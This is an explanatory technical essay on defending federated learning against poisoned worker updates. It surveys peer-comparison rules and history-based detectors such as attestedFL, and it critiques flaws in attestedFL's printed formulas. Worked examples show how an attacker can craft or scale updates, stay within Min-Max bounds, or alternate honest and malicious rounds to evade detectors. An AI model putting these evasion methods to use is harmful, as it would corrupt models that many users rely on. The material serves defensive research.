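# Detecting malicious federated-learning workers from their training history

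## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the case for looking at history

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate participants, such as phones, hospitals or cars, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, called a worker here and a "client" in many papers, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server combines the results into a new shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name. The work was done at Google with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful training data, but it is private and there is a lot of it.

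The server never sees the workers' data, so it has no direct way to tell whether a worker trained on anything. A worker can send back invented numbers, and the server will mix them into the model that everyone uses. Researchers call this poisoning. Most defences look at one round at a time and discount the submissions that differ most from the rest. Fewer defences judge each worker by a record kept over many rounds. Keeping records takes extra work, but it is meant to prevent problems that arise without them.

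### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round the server picks a random share of the workers and sends them the global model, which is the current shared set of weights. Each chosen worker takes a small batch of its own examples, works out which change to the weights would lower the error on them, takes a small step that way, and repeats, often for several passes over its data. The weights it ends up with are its local model. It returns them, and the server averages the local models, giving more weight to workers with more data:

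$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the local model of worker $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all participating workers.

A worker's update is its local model minus the global model it started from. Averaging the local models gives the same result as averaging the updates and adding the average to the old global model. Papers therefore use the two interchangeably, so anyone implementing a formula has to check whether it takes models or updates.

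Whether averaging the weights of two neural networks produces a good network can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but beat both of them on the full training set when they had started from the same weights. Workers in federated averaging also share starting weights, because each begins the round from the same global model.

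Three workers, each with 100 examples, are training a toy model whose two weights are currently (1.0, 2.0). Workers A and B are honest. Worker C might be honest or malicious.

| Worker | Local model it returns | Update |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.4, 2.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| B | (1.6, 2.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| C, if honest | (1.5, 2.6) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| C, if malicious | (−1.5, 0.2) | (−2.5, −1.8) |

If C is honest, the average update is (0.5, 0.4) and the global model moves to (1.5, 2.4). If C is malicious, the average update is (−0.5, −0.4) and the global model moves to (0.5, 1.6). The model then moves just as far in the opposite direction, even though two of the three workers sent honest updates.

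Adding honest workers would not have prevented this. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single worker can force any weighted average to whatever result it likes if it knows what the others will send. With equal weights, it multiplies the result it wants by the number of workers and subtracts the other workers' updates. C calculated its update this way: 3 × (−0.5, −0.4) minus (1.0, 0.6) is (−2.5, −1.8). An attacker who can't see the other updates has to guess, but a rough guess still does a lot of damage.

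### What attackers are after

An untargeted attack makes the global model worse in general, while a targeted attack causes particular errors chosen by the attacker and keeps accuracy high on everything else. *STAR-FL*, a defence from August 2026, describes a targeted attack in which malicious workers add a trigger to their training samples once every three rounds. A trigger is a pattern that makes the finished model respond as the attacker wants. Attacking only in some rounds makes the workers harder to notice.

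*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) separates two ways an attacker can produce a false submission: data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a worker's dataset and then trains on it, and model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the submission directly. The distinction matters a lot for defences that use history, because a worker with tampered data really is training.

### Comparing workers with one another

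A server needs a measure of how different two submissions are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

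In the toy example, A's and B's updates are 0.28 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A's update and C's malicious one are 3.5 apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.99. If C shrinks its update to a tenth of its size, (−0.25, −0.18), the distance from A's update drops to 0.75 but the cosine similarity stays at −0.99. Cosine similarity depends only on an update's direction, while distance also depends on its length.

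The classic defences compare the submissions within one round (peer comparison). Under Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, the server adds up each submission's squared distances to its nearest $n - f - 2$ neighbours and keeps only the submission with the smallest sum. Here $n$ is now the number of workers and $f$ is the number of attackers the server has to withstand. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat every weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

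These rules work on easy cases. When C is malicious, the median of the three updates is (0.4, 0.2), so the global model moves to (1.4, 2.2), close to where it should have gone. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so Krum needs at least five workers to withstand one attacker.

All three rely on honest submissions resembling each other. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest workers' gradients (the directions of change computed from their data) are independent draws from one distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume the same of the data itself. Such draws are called IID, for independent and identically distributed. Data whose distribution differs from worker to worker is non-IID, and McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining property of federated learning, because one person's phone use is not representative of everyone's.

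Suppose an honest worker D, whose data is unusual, joins A and B and sends the update (−0.4, 0.8). D's update is at a right angle to A's and 1.0 away from it, while the shrunken false update was only 0.75 away. So if the server judges updates by their distance from A's, D looks worse than the attacker.

D also gives the attacker a wider range of distances to work within. A and B alone were 0.28 apart, but with D present, the two most distant honest updates are 1.08 apart. The shrunken false update lies within 1.03 of every honest one, so it meets the condition of a known attack, Min-Max. As Gangwal and colleagues describe it, the attacker keeps the false update no farther from any other update than the two most distant honest ones are from each other. The false update still cuts the average movement of the first weight from 0.20 to 0.09. Its angle to A would expose this crude version, but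 an attacker can choose the angle too.

Peer comparison can fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained on an imbalanced version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class lie close together, so under Krum and the median the server kept choosing gradients from the two most common classes. The model learned those two and ignored the other eight. This happened with IID data, since all the workers drew from the same pool. When data is non-IID, rules that discard rare gradients can exclude an honest worker entirely because its data is unusual.

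Later papers report much the same problem. *GuardFed* (2025) attributes the failure to using similarity to spot outliers, which works for IID data but breaks down otherwise. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), ordinary variation among honest workers with non-IID data already comes close to the detection threshold, which leaves little margin for filtering out attacks.

Peer comparison can still work despite these problems. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, the same three researchers, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), built attacks that exploit non-IID data and then showed that bucketing, an extra step that takes little computation, lets existing rules cope with them. But someone who wants to identify the malicious workers, and not only limit their effect, has good reason to look for evidence besides disagreement with other workers.

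### Small pushes that add up

A second argument for keeping records holds even when all the data is IID. Honest gradients are noisy because each comes from a small sample. An attacker can hide a bias in that noise, too small to detect in one round, and repeat it in the same direction every round.

In *Learning from History* Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without memory can deal with this. They consider any method whose output stays the same if someone shuffles, within each round, which worker sent which gradient. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all qualify. For every such method there is a learning problem, even a well-behaved convex one, on which the expected error stays at least of order

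$$\frac{\delta \sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share of the workers, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient noise and $\mu$ measures how sharply curved the problem is. With enough workers, more rounds of training don't remove this error.

Memory helps because a steady push accumulates faster than noise. Over 100 rounds, the sum of independent noise grows about tenfold, while a constant push grows a hundredfold. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to detect malicious workers. The server keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and permanently expels any worker whose sum strays too far from a median-like reference among the workers. The allowed distance grows only with about the square root of the window's length, so a constant push eventually exceeds it.

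The theorem requires the malicious workers to be the same ones throughout, a condition that matters to anyone building a detector. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attacker can act through different workers in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance.

The theorem shows that some memory is necessary, but not that a worker should be compared with its own past. The paper's remedy instead smooths each worker's gradients over time, then passes them to a robust aggregation rule that still compares workers with one another.

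### Is this worker training at all?

Judging a worker against its own earlier submissions requires an assumption about how honest and malicious workers differ over time. Ranwa Al Mallah and colleagues supply one with attestedFL, a defence they first described in the preprint *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021). An honest worker starts each round from the global model and fits it to the same kind of data as before, so over many rounds it should advance toward a goal. A worker that fabricates its submissions makes no such progress, which should be visible in its history even if each submission would pass on its own. In principle, an honest worker with unusual data should not be flagged, because it makes progress on its data too.

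In their threat model, the attacker controls only some of the workers. The server is honest, and the attacker can't interfere with the aggregation. The malicious workers may collude, and they may attack continuously or at different stages of training. Their attacks are untargeted and aim to disrupt the training.

The server runs three tests. It checks whether the worker's local model converges toward the global model over the rounds. It measures how much the direction of the worker's updates changes from one round to the next. It also checks whether the worker's current local model does better than its earlier ones on a held-out set, a small labelled dataset that the server keeps.

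Al Mallah and colleagues claim that a server which judges workers one at a time needs no upper bound on the number of attackers. This would be an advantage over Krum, which needs that figure, $f$. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024) argue in *ASMR* that nobody running a real federation knows $f$. Their method doesn't need it either, though it still compares workers within a round. It ranks workers by how far their angles lie from everyone else's and cuts at the largest gap. But they assume that malicious workers don't coordinate, and they tested the method only on homogeneous data.

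The claim holds only to the extent that the verdict depends on one worker's record, and many defences that use history don't meet that condition. The defence by Allen-Zhu and colleagues needs an honest majority because its reference comes from the other workers. *STAR-FL* predicts each worker's update from that worker's past updates, but it then sorts the workers into two clusters and flags the smaller one. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) measures submissions against a baseline of updates the server accepted earlier. Even attestedFL depends partly on the other workers, because its convergence test uses the global model as the reference point. If attackers make up most of the federation and the server hasn't yet caught them, they will have partly shaped that model.

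The more serious worry is that the premise only separates workers that train from workers that don't, and malicious workers can train too. Someone who mislabels a dataset and then trains on it faithfully is still advancing toward a goal, even though the goal is bad. The premise is plausible against fabricated updates, which attestedFL is meant to detect.

The preprint was posted in January 2021 and last revised in January 2022. The journal version, by Al Mallah, Lopez and colleagues (2023), appeared in *IEEE Access* under the same title. Three of its four authors later applied the idea to connected cars in *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024). The journal abstract omits the preprint abstract's figure of a 12% to 58% gain in accuracy and adds the restriction that attestedFL detects malicious workers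 "in small to medium federation size". McMahan and colleagues had expected any one phone to join only a few rounds a day, and a worker that rarely participates leaves the server very little history to judge.

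## What the server must see and store before it can judge a worker

attestedFL's tests compare what a worker sends now with what the same worker sent before. The server can only do this if each worker keeps one identity from round to round, if it can see every submission separately, and if workers come back often enough to leave a record. Many federations fail at least one of these conditions, often because their designers put privacy first.

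### Institutions and phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two typical settings. In cross-silo learning, the workers are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually 2 to 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and almost all are always available. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range and says each organisation will probably stay throughout training. In cross-device learning, the workers are phones and other small devices, up to ten billion of them. The server has no identifiers for them, and a phone will probably help train a given model only once.

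A history-based detector suits the hospitals well. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a harder case, Google's production system, in which phones are deliberately anonymous. It uses Android's remote attestation, which helps confirm that a genuine device is running the genuine app. (attestedFL is unrelated to this mechanism, despite its name.) Remote attestation gives some protection against compromised phones, but none against someone who steers the model with many uncompromised ones. The system also adds up the updates in memory and writes only the total to storage. This prevents an intruder in the data centre from attacking a log of individual updates, but it also means that a history-based detector would not have the log it needs.

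*FedPoP* (2025), a scheme for proving that a worker took part in training, treats linking several generations of models to one worker as a privacy attack. A pseudonym that lasts for one training run would be enough for a detector, but it would still link the worker's models across that run. The pseudonym would also have to be hard to replace, because an excluded worker that can register again starts with a clean record.

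### When the server sees only a sum

Even a server that can identify its workers may not see each worker's update. Updates can leak information about the training data, so some federations use secure aggregation. *CQSA* (2026) defines this as a method that gives the server the sum of the updates while keeping each individual update hidden.

In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues use, the workers first set up shared secrets. Each worker then masks its update and uploads the result. The server adds up the masked updates, and the workers reveal just enough for it to unmask the total. As a simplified example, take the earlier updates to the first weight, which were 0.4 from A, 0.6 from B and −2.5 from the malicious C. Suppose A and B share the secret number 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 5. The first worker in each pair adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it, so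 A sends 10.4, B sends −1.4 and C sends −10.5. The secret numbers cancel in the sum, and the server gets −1.5, the same total as if all three updates had been −0.5. Neither attestedFL's tests nor Krum can run on that total.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists other ways to hide individual messages from the operator, including trusted hardware, which keeps data confidential while processing it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system of this kind, which trains models for Gboard, the company's Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data. Only programs published in advance can process it, and they run inside the trusted hardware. The phones no longer compute updates, so a malicious phone can falsify its data but can't directly write a false update, the attack attestedFL was built for. Any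 detector would have to run inside the hardware as part of the published program.

A server can still learn something about individual workers from sums if it gets several of them. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) uses two methods that do this. In FedGT, the workers belong to overlapping groups, and the server sees one total per group. The paper gives an example with five workers in three groups: {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If only the first group's model tests badly, the likely culprit is worker 3, because workers 1 and 4 also belong to groups that passed. If all three test badly, the culprit could be worker 4 alone or workers 3 and 5 together. FedGT therefore estimates how likely each worker is to be malicious.

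The other method, Quality Inference (QI), was designed for phones and scores workers by the rounds they take part in. When a round improves the model more than the round before, its participants gain a point and the previous round's participants lose one. Participants in a round that fails to improve the model also lose a point. The server builds a history for each worker without seeing any worker's update, but it must know who took part in each round.

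Xhemrishi and colleagues adapted both methods to 15 workers who all join every round, and repeated the tests over 20 rounds with new groups each time. The table gives the methods' F1 scores with five attackers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. F1 combines the share of flagged workers who are malicious with the share of malicious workers who get flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | IID data | Non-IID data |
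|---|---|---|
| QI, many rounds | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| FedGT, many rounds | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| QI, best single round | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| FedGT, best single round | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Cosine similarity, with every submission visible | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Both methods worked better with many rounds. On non-IID data, QI beat a simple cosine test with access to every submission, although its score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.22). But more rounds also weaken privacy. Late in training, a worker's local models barely change from one round to the next, so a server that sees sums over different groups in nearby rounds may be able to work out individual models. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave this problem open.

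Encryption is another possible approach. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, which computes similarity signals using a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. This is closer to what attestedFL needs, since attestedFL's angle test is also a similarity calculation.

### How much to keep

A server that sees every submission has to decide how much of each one to store. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network used in one attestedFL experiment, has 11,173,962 weights. At 4 bytes a weight, one copy takes about 45 MB, so storing one for each of 10,000 workers takes about 450 GB. The table shows the totals after 100 rounds if every worker joins every round.

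| What the server keeps for each worker | Total for 10,000 workers |
|---|---|
| Every submission | 45 TB |
| The last 10 submissions | 4.5 TB |
| The last 10 and a running sum | 4.9 TB |
| The previous submission and 100 rounds of three scores | 450 GB |
| 100 rounds of three scores only | 12 MB |

Storing every update a worker sends lets the server compute any signal later, including signals devised after training began. A running sum preserves the total of those updates but not their timing. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced MUD-HoG, which combines such a sum with the worker's last few updates, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

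attestedFL keeps only the previous local model, along with a sliding window of past distances, cosine similarities and errors. According to *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, some earlier implementations ran out of memory. The experiments had at most 50 workers, but 50 workers over 200 rounds produce as many local models as 10,000 workers in one round.

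The server can compute most of the scores as soon as a submission arrives. The distance test uses the new local model and the global model, and the held-out test uses the new local model and the previous error. Only the angle test needs the worker's previous local model, and it uses just the output layer. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 weights. Storing only those weights for 10,000 workers would take about 200 MB, instead of 450 GB for the full models, and would not change the test's result.

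A server that keeps only scores can't turn them back into models, so anyone who changes a scoring formula halfway through training has to start that history again. Storing compressed submissions is a compromise. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, rebuilt Flanders, an earlier detector that analyses sequences of updates. They reduced each update to 128 numbers because full updates took too much memory and gave unstable distances. At that size, 100 rounds for 10,000 workers take about 0.5 GB. *FedLNS* (2026) stores only the most recent signature from each worker it has seen.

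The server should also keep the global model from every round. All workers share it, so storing it takes only 45 MB a round, and the server needs it to convert a stored local model into an update later.

### Warm-up and window length

At the start of training, every local model may be far from the global model, so a large distance is weak evidence that a worker is malicious. attestedFL therefore has a warm-up period. In the MNIST test that used all three defences, Al Mallah and colleagues switched them on after 10 rounds.

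Attackers face no history test during the warm-up. In an experiment on recognising how people travel, the model recovered better from early attacks than from late ones, so some of the damage may be temporary. The server can also use the median or another peer-comparison rule until the histories are long enough. But good behaviour during the warm-up doesn't prove that a worker is honest, because in one attack Al Mallah and colleagues tested, the worker behaves well for a fixed number of rounds and then starts to poison.

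After the warm-up, the server has to choose how many past scores to average. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 for honest workers and 1 for malicious ones, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each round. The server flags a worker whose average reaches 0.5.

| Window | Chance that an honest worker is over the line at a given check | Malicious rounds before an attacker's expected average reaches 0.5 |
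|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | 16% | 2 |
| 25 rounds | 0.6% | 13 |
| 100 rounds | about 1 in 3.5 million | 50 |

A short window produces many false alarms, but a long one lets a worker with a good record attack for a long time before its average reveals the attack. As a compromise, attestedFL's convergence test gives recent rounds more weight. An attacker can also keep its average low over a window of any length by alternating between honest and malicious rounds.

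### When workers join only some rounds

All of this gets harder when workers miss rounds. If a worker joins each round with probability $q$, a window of $T$ rounds contains $qT$ of its submissions on average. The chance that it contains at least $m$ is limited by Markov's inequality, where $K$ is the number of submissions:

$$\Pr[K \ge m] \le \frac{qT}{m}$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, workers make one submission on average. At most 10% of workers can be expected to have ten or more, since otherwise the average would be above one. If participation is independent from round to round, the chance of ten or more is only about 1 in 13 million, and about 26% of workers have at least the two submissions that a comparison requires.

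Behfar and Mortier built a theorem on this bound. They assume that honest and malicious workers alike join each round independently with probability $q$, that a malicious worker adds the same bias $b$ to every update, and that the detector waits for at least $m$ observations. They also let the detector look along the direction of $b$, which is generous, because a real detector wouldn't know it. Even so, a standard statistical test needs

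$$K \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

observations. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise along that direction, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $1-\beta$ is the chance of catching an attacker, and each $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve. For a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection and a bias half as large as the noise's standard deviation, the detector needs 32 observations. At $q = 0.01$ that takes 3,200 rounds on average. A 5% false-alarm rate would also flag 500 out of 10,000 honest workers, and a stricter test needs still more observations.

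Behfar and Mortier conclude that detectors based on individual histories fail with high probability under intermittent participation. This holds only when $qT$ is small compared with the number of observations needed. At $q = 0.2$, 99.8% of workers have at least ten submissions in 100 rounds. Their experiments with 100 simulated workers don't establish the general conclusion either. Their version of Flanders ended near 0.55 at $q = 0.2$ and at 0.55 to 0.6 at $q = 0.5$, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If missing observations were the main problem, more participation should have helped more. They also filled each missing round with a copy of the worker's last update, which may have hidden real changes.

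For phones, though, the pessimism is justified. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training with 6,500 phones per round, drawn from populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one user, and it gives stronger guarantees when each phone takes part less often and at longer intervals. A timer on the phone therefore stops it from rejoining too soon. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that each phone records when it last took part and waits a minimum number of steps before rejoining, so the server doesn't need to identify the phone.

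For the Spanish-language model, a 24-hour timer kept each phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart, so no phone could appear more than ten times in a run of 3,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues mention timers of 144 hours in the same system.

Long gaps also make the few available observations harder to compare, because each submission starts from a different global model. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that any state kept from a phone's last appearance is likely to be stale by its next one. *FedPCD* (2026), an aggregation method, reuses the updates of absent workers. With 30 workers, 10% participation and a memory of 10 rounds, it represents about 21 workers on average. A longer memory would cover more workers but with older updates, and a detector that relies on stored updates faces the same trade-off.

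Suppose honest worker A from the toy example returns after 313 rounds. A first trained from the global model (1.0, 2.0) and sent the update (0.4, 0.2). The global model has since moved to (3.0, 2.5), a little past what A's data supports for the first weight, so A now sends (−0.2, 0.1). The cosine similarity between the two updates is −0.6. A detector that ignored the gap would register an abrupt reversal, even though A trained honestly both times. The server should therefore store the round number with every record and not compare submissions that are too far apart. This limit doesn't affect a hospital that joins every round, because its gap is always one, but it may leave nothing to compare for a Gboard phone.

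## Tracking whether a local model converges toward the global model

attestedFL's first test, attestedFL-1, relies on a simple expectation. While the global model is still poor, an honest worker finds a lot to change in it, so its local model ends up far from the one it received. As the global model improves there is less to change, and the distance should shrink. A worker that invents its weights has no reason to show the same pattern. The expectation is reasonable, but the formulas in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* don't implement it as printed, and even a repaired version has trouble with honest workers whose data differ.

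### The distance and its expected course

In each round the server measures how far the local model that came back is from the global model it sent out, which is the length of the worker's update:

$$\Delta_j(t) = \lVert LM_j^{t+1} - GM^t \rVert$$

Here $GM^t$ is the global model in round $t$, and $LM_j^{t+1}$ is the local model that worker $j$ trained from it. In the toy example from the first section, the distance is 0.45 for worker A, 0.72 for worker B and 3.08 for worker C, which is malicious.

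The server has to measure distances from the global model the worker started from, not the new one it computes afterwards. C's attack moved the global model to (0.5, 1.6). Measured from there, A's distance rises to 1.08 and B's to 1.36, while C's falls to 2.44, so the honest workers would look worse and the attacker would look better.

*Recursive Euclidean Distance Based Robust Aggregation Technique For Federated Learning* (2023) describes a method that uses the same distance in each round to determine how much a worker's local model counts in the average, without using any history. In attestedFL-1, the server tracks each worker's distance over many rounds, starting after the warm-up.

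Al Mallah and colleagues expect the distance to change differently for each type of worker. An honest worker's distance should settle, preferably close to zero. A targeted attacker keeps trying to replace the global model with one fixed malicious model, so its distance should grow toward some large value. An untargeted attacker aims at a different malicious model every round, so its distance should fluctuate randomly and never settle.

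The prediction for targeted attackers is doubtful. To install a malicious model $MM$, the attacker submits roughly

$$GM^t + \frac{n}{r}(MM - GM^t)$$

where $n$ is the number of workers and $r$ scales the step that the server takes. With ten workers and $r = 1$, the attacker's distance is ten times the gap between the malicious model and the global one. It stays large only as long as the honest workers keep the global model away from $MM$. If the attack succeeds, the next global model is close to $MM$ and the distance drops to almost nothing. A targeted attacker can also skip the scaling and just train on poisoned data, in which case its distance may follow the same course as an honest worker's.

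The prediction for untargeted attackers holds only if they are careless, because an attacker chooses the length of its update. It can pick a new random direction every round and scale the update to a length that an honest worker might send. C's shrunken update from the first section has a length of 0.31, shorter than A's or B's. Al Mallah and colleagues foresee this and rely on the angle test to detect such attackers.

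They also accept that attestedFL-1 won't catch a worker that returns the global model unchanged, since this isn't a successful attack. Such a worker does slow training, though. If C copies the global model, the average update is (0.33, 0.2), compared with (0.5, 0.3) for A and B alone.

### A distance that shrinks too slowly

An attacker's distance can tend to zero while its updates still add up to a large push. Al Mallah and colleagues give the example of a worker whose distance in round $t$ is $1/t$. It starts at 1, falls to 0.5 and then 0.33, and by round 250 it is 0.004, which looks like convergence. But if all the updates point the same way, their total is

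$$\sum_{t=1}^{250} \frac{1}{t} \approx 6.1$$

and it keeps growing without limit as training goes on. If the distance were $1/t^2$, the total would never exceed 1.65. So the server should check how fast the distance falls, as well as whether it falls at all.

The actual damage is smaller than 6.1. With ten workers, the server divides each push by ten, which reduces the total to 0.61, and the honest workers' updates counteract the displacement. If they undo a fifth of any displacement in each round, the global model at round 250 is only about 0.002 from where it would have been without the attack.

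Many training schedules lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) over time. If it falls as $1/t$, the honest workers' corrections shrink as fast as the attacker's updates, which makes the attack more dangerous. With the same numbers, the global model drifts toward a point 0.5 away from where it should be.

Measuring how fast the distance falls doesn't necessarily expose this attacker either. Suppose an honest worker's distance starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% every round. Between rounds 100 and 101 it falls by only 0.000003, because little distance is left. The attacker's distance falls by 0.0001 over the same round, so the attacker appears to converge 37 times faster, even though this is a decline of only 1%. attestedFL-1 tracks the distance itself, but to catch this attack a server should track the logarithm of the distance, because changes in the logarithm measure relative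 decline.

### What the rate formula rewards

To measure how fast a worker converges, Al Mallah and colleagues define what they call a weighted-average rate of decrease. In the preprint's final revision the formula is

$$\Delta'_j(t) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{t_c}^{t}\left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{t}{c}\big(\Delta_j(t+1) - \Delta_j(t)\big)\right)\right)$$

where $t_c$ is the first round after the warm-up and $c = t - t_c$ is the number of rounds since then. The letter $t$ stands for both the current round and the rounds being added up, so $s$ stands for the latter from here on. A falling distance gives a negative score, and a lower score means faster convergence.

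The problem is that the change in distance sits inside the exponential, which gives a fall much more weight than an equal rise. If $s/c$ is 1, a rise of 2 contributes 0.86 to the sum and a fall of 2 contributes −6.39. A worker whose distance rises by 2 and then immediately falls by 2 has made no progress, yet it scores −5.5 before the division by $c$.

This happens with any fluctuation. If the changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $d$, each term's expected value is

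$$1 - e^{(sd/c)^2/2}$$

which is always negative and becomes more so as $d$ grows. The more erratic a worker is, the faster it seems to converge. An untargeted attacker, whose distance is supposed to give it away by jumping about, gets an excellent score.

The accompanying text describes something different. It says that recent changes should count for more, which fits a formula in which the change multiplies the weight:

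$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{s}\left(1 - e^{-s/c}\right)\big(\Delta_j(s+1) - \Delta_j(s)\big)$$

Now the weights grow with $s$, and a rise and a fall of the same size nearly cancel if they come close together. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $c$ makes the result a weighted mean of the changes.

Take the distances of two workers over six rounds, counted from the end of the warm-up:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
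|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Erratic worker | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

There are five changes, so $c$ is 5 and the weights are 0.18, 0.33, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.63. The honest worker's changes are −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives −0.40. The erratic worker's changes are 1, −2, 2, −2 and 1, and the same calculation gives −0.04.

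| Calculation | Honest worker | Erratic worker |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside the exponential, as printed | −0.11 | −0.73 |
| Change times weight, divided by $c$ | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Change times weight, divided by the sum of the weights | −0.19 | −0.02 |

The printed formula gives the erratic worker a convergence rate almost seven times the honest worker's, even though the erratic worker ends exactly as far from the global model as it started. Both versions of the other formula rank the two workers correctly.

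But they don't do so reliably. If the server runs the check one round earlier, when the erratic worker's distance is 1.0, the weighted means are −0.22 for the honest worker and −0.44 for the erratic one. An average of changes depends heavily on where the window begins and ends, and an unweighted average depends only on that, because the values in between cancel out.

A longer window helps. The server can also record how much the changes vary, which attestedFL-1 doesn't do. Over all six rounds, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.15 for the honest worker and 1.67 for the erratic one, a much clearer difference than in any of the averages. An attacker that controls the length of its updates can still fake a smooth decline, so this check catches only careless attackers.

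The weights also depend on where the round count $s$ starts. If $s$ counts from the start of training, the five weights after a ten-round warm-up range only from 0.89 to 0.95, so recent changes count for little more than old ones. With short windows, the server should count from the start of the window.

### A rule that almost nobody can pass

Once every worker has a score, the server needs a threshold. Al Mallah and colleagues calculate a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ across all workers in each round. They write that the server should exclude workers whose rate of convergence falls below $\mu - 4\sigma$. But the printed rule, which also appears in their algorithm, is

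$$\text{accept } j \text{ if } \Delta'_j(t) \le \mu(t) - 4\sigma(t), \text{ otherwise reject}$$

So the text excludes the workers below the line, while the rule accepts only those workers. The confusion probably comes from the sign, because a low rate in the text means slow convergence, but a low score in the formula means fast convergence. Taken literally, the text excludes the workers that converge fastest, even though honest workers should, according to the paper, have lower scores than malicious ones.

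A second mismatch is that the paper computes the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the workers' distances, but compares it with a rate. Suppose the mean distance is 1.0. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is 0.6, and both workers in the example pass because their rates are well below it. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is −0.2. With the printed rate formula, the honest worker then fails at −0.11 and the erratic one passes at −0.73. The result depends mostly on how much the distances vary between workers, which has little to do with whether any of them is converging.

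Taking the mean and standard deviation over the rates removes that mismatch but not the main fault. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of values that lie at least $k$ standard deviations below their mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

For $k = 4$ that is 1 in 17. At least 16 out of 17 workers would fail the printed rule however well they trained, and in a federation with fewer than 17 workers nobody would pass. (The only exception is when all the rates are identical.)

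Reversing the rule, so that the server rejects workers more than four standard deviations above the mean, creates the opposite problem. With 9 workers, the server can never reject anyone, because no value can lie more than 2.83 standard deviations from the mean. A worker reaches this limit when, for example, its rate is 9 and the other eight have a rate of 0. The mean is then 1 and the standard deviation 2.83, so that worker is 8 ÷ 2.83 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. Raising its rate to 9,000 leaves it at the same 2.83, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to its distance from the mean.

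Larger federations only partly solve this problem. With 50 workers, the most in any attestedFL experiment, two attackers with the same bad score can be 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, but three can reach only 3.96, so the rule would reject none of them. A server using this rule can never reject more than 1 worker in 17 at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that attestedFL needs no limit on the number of attackers.

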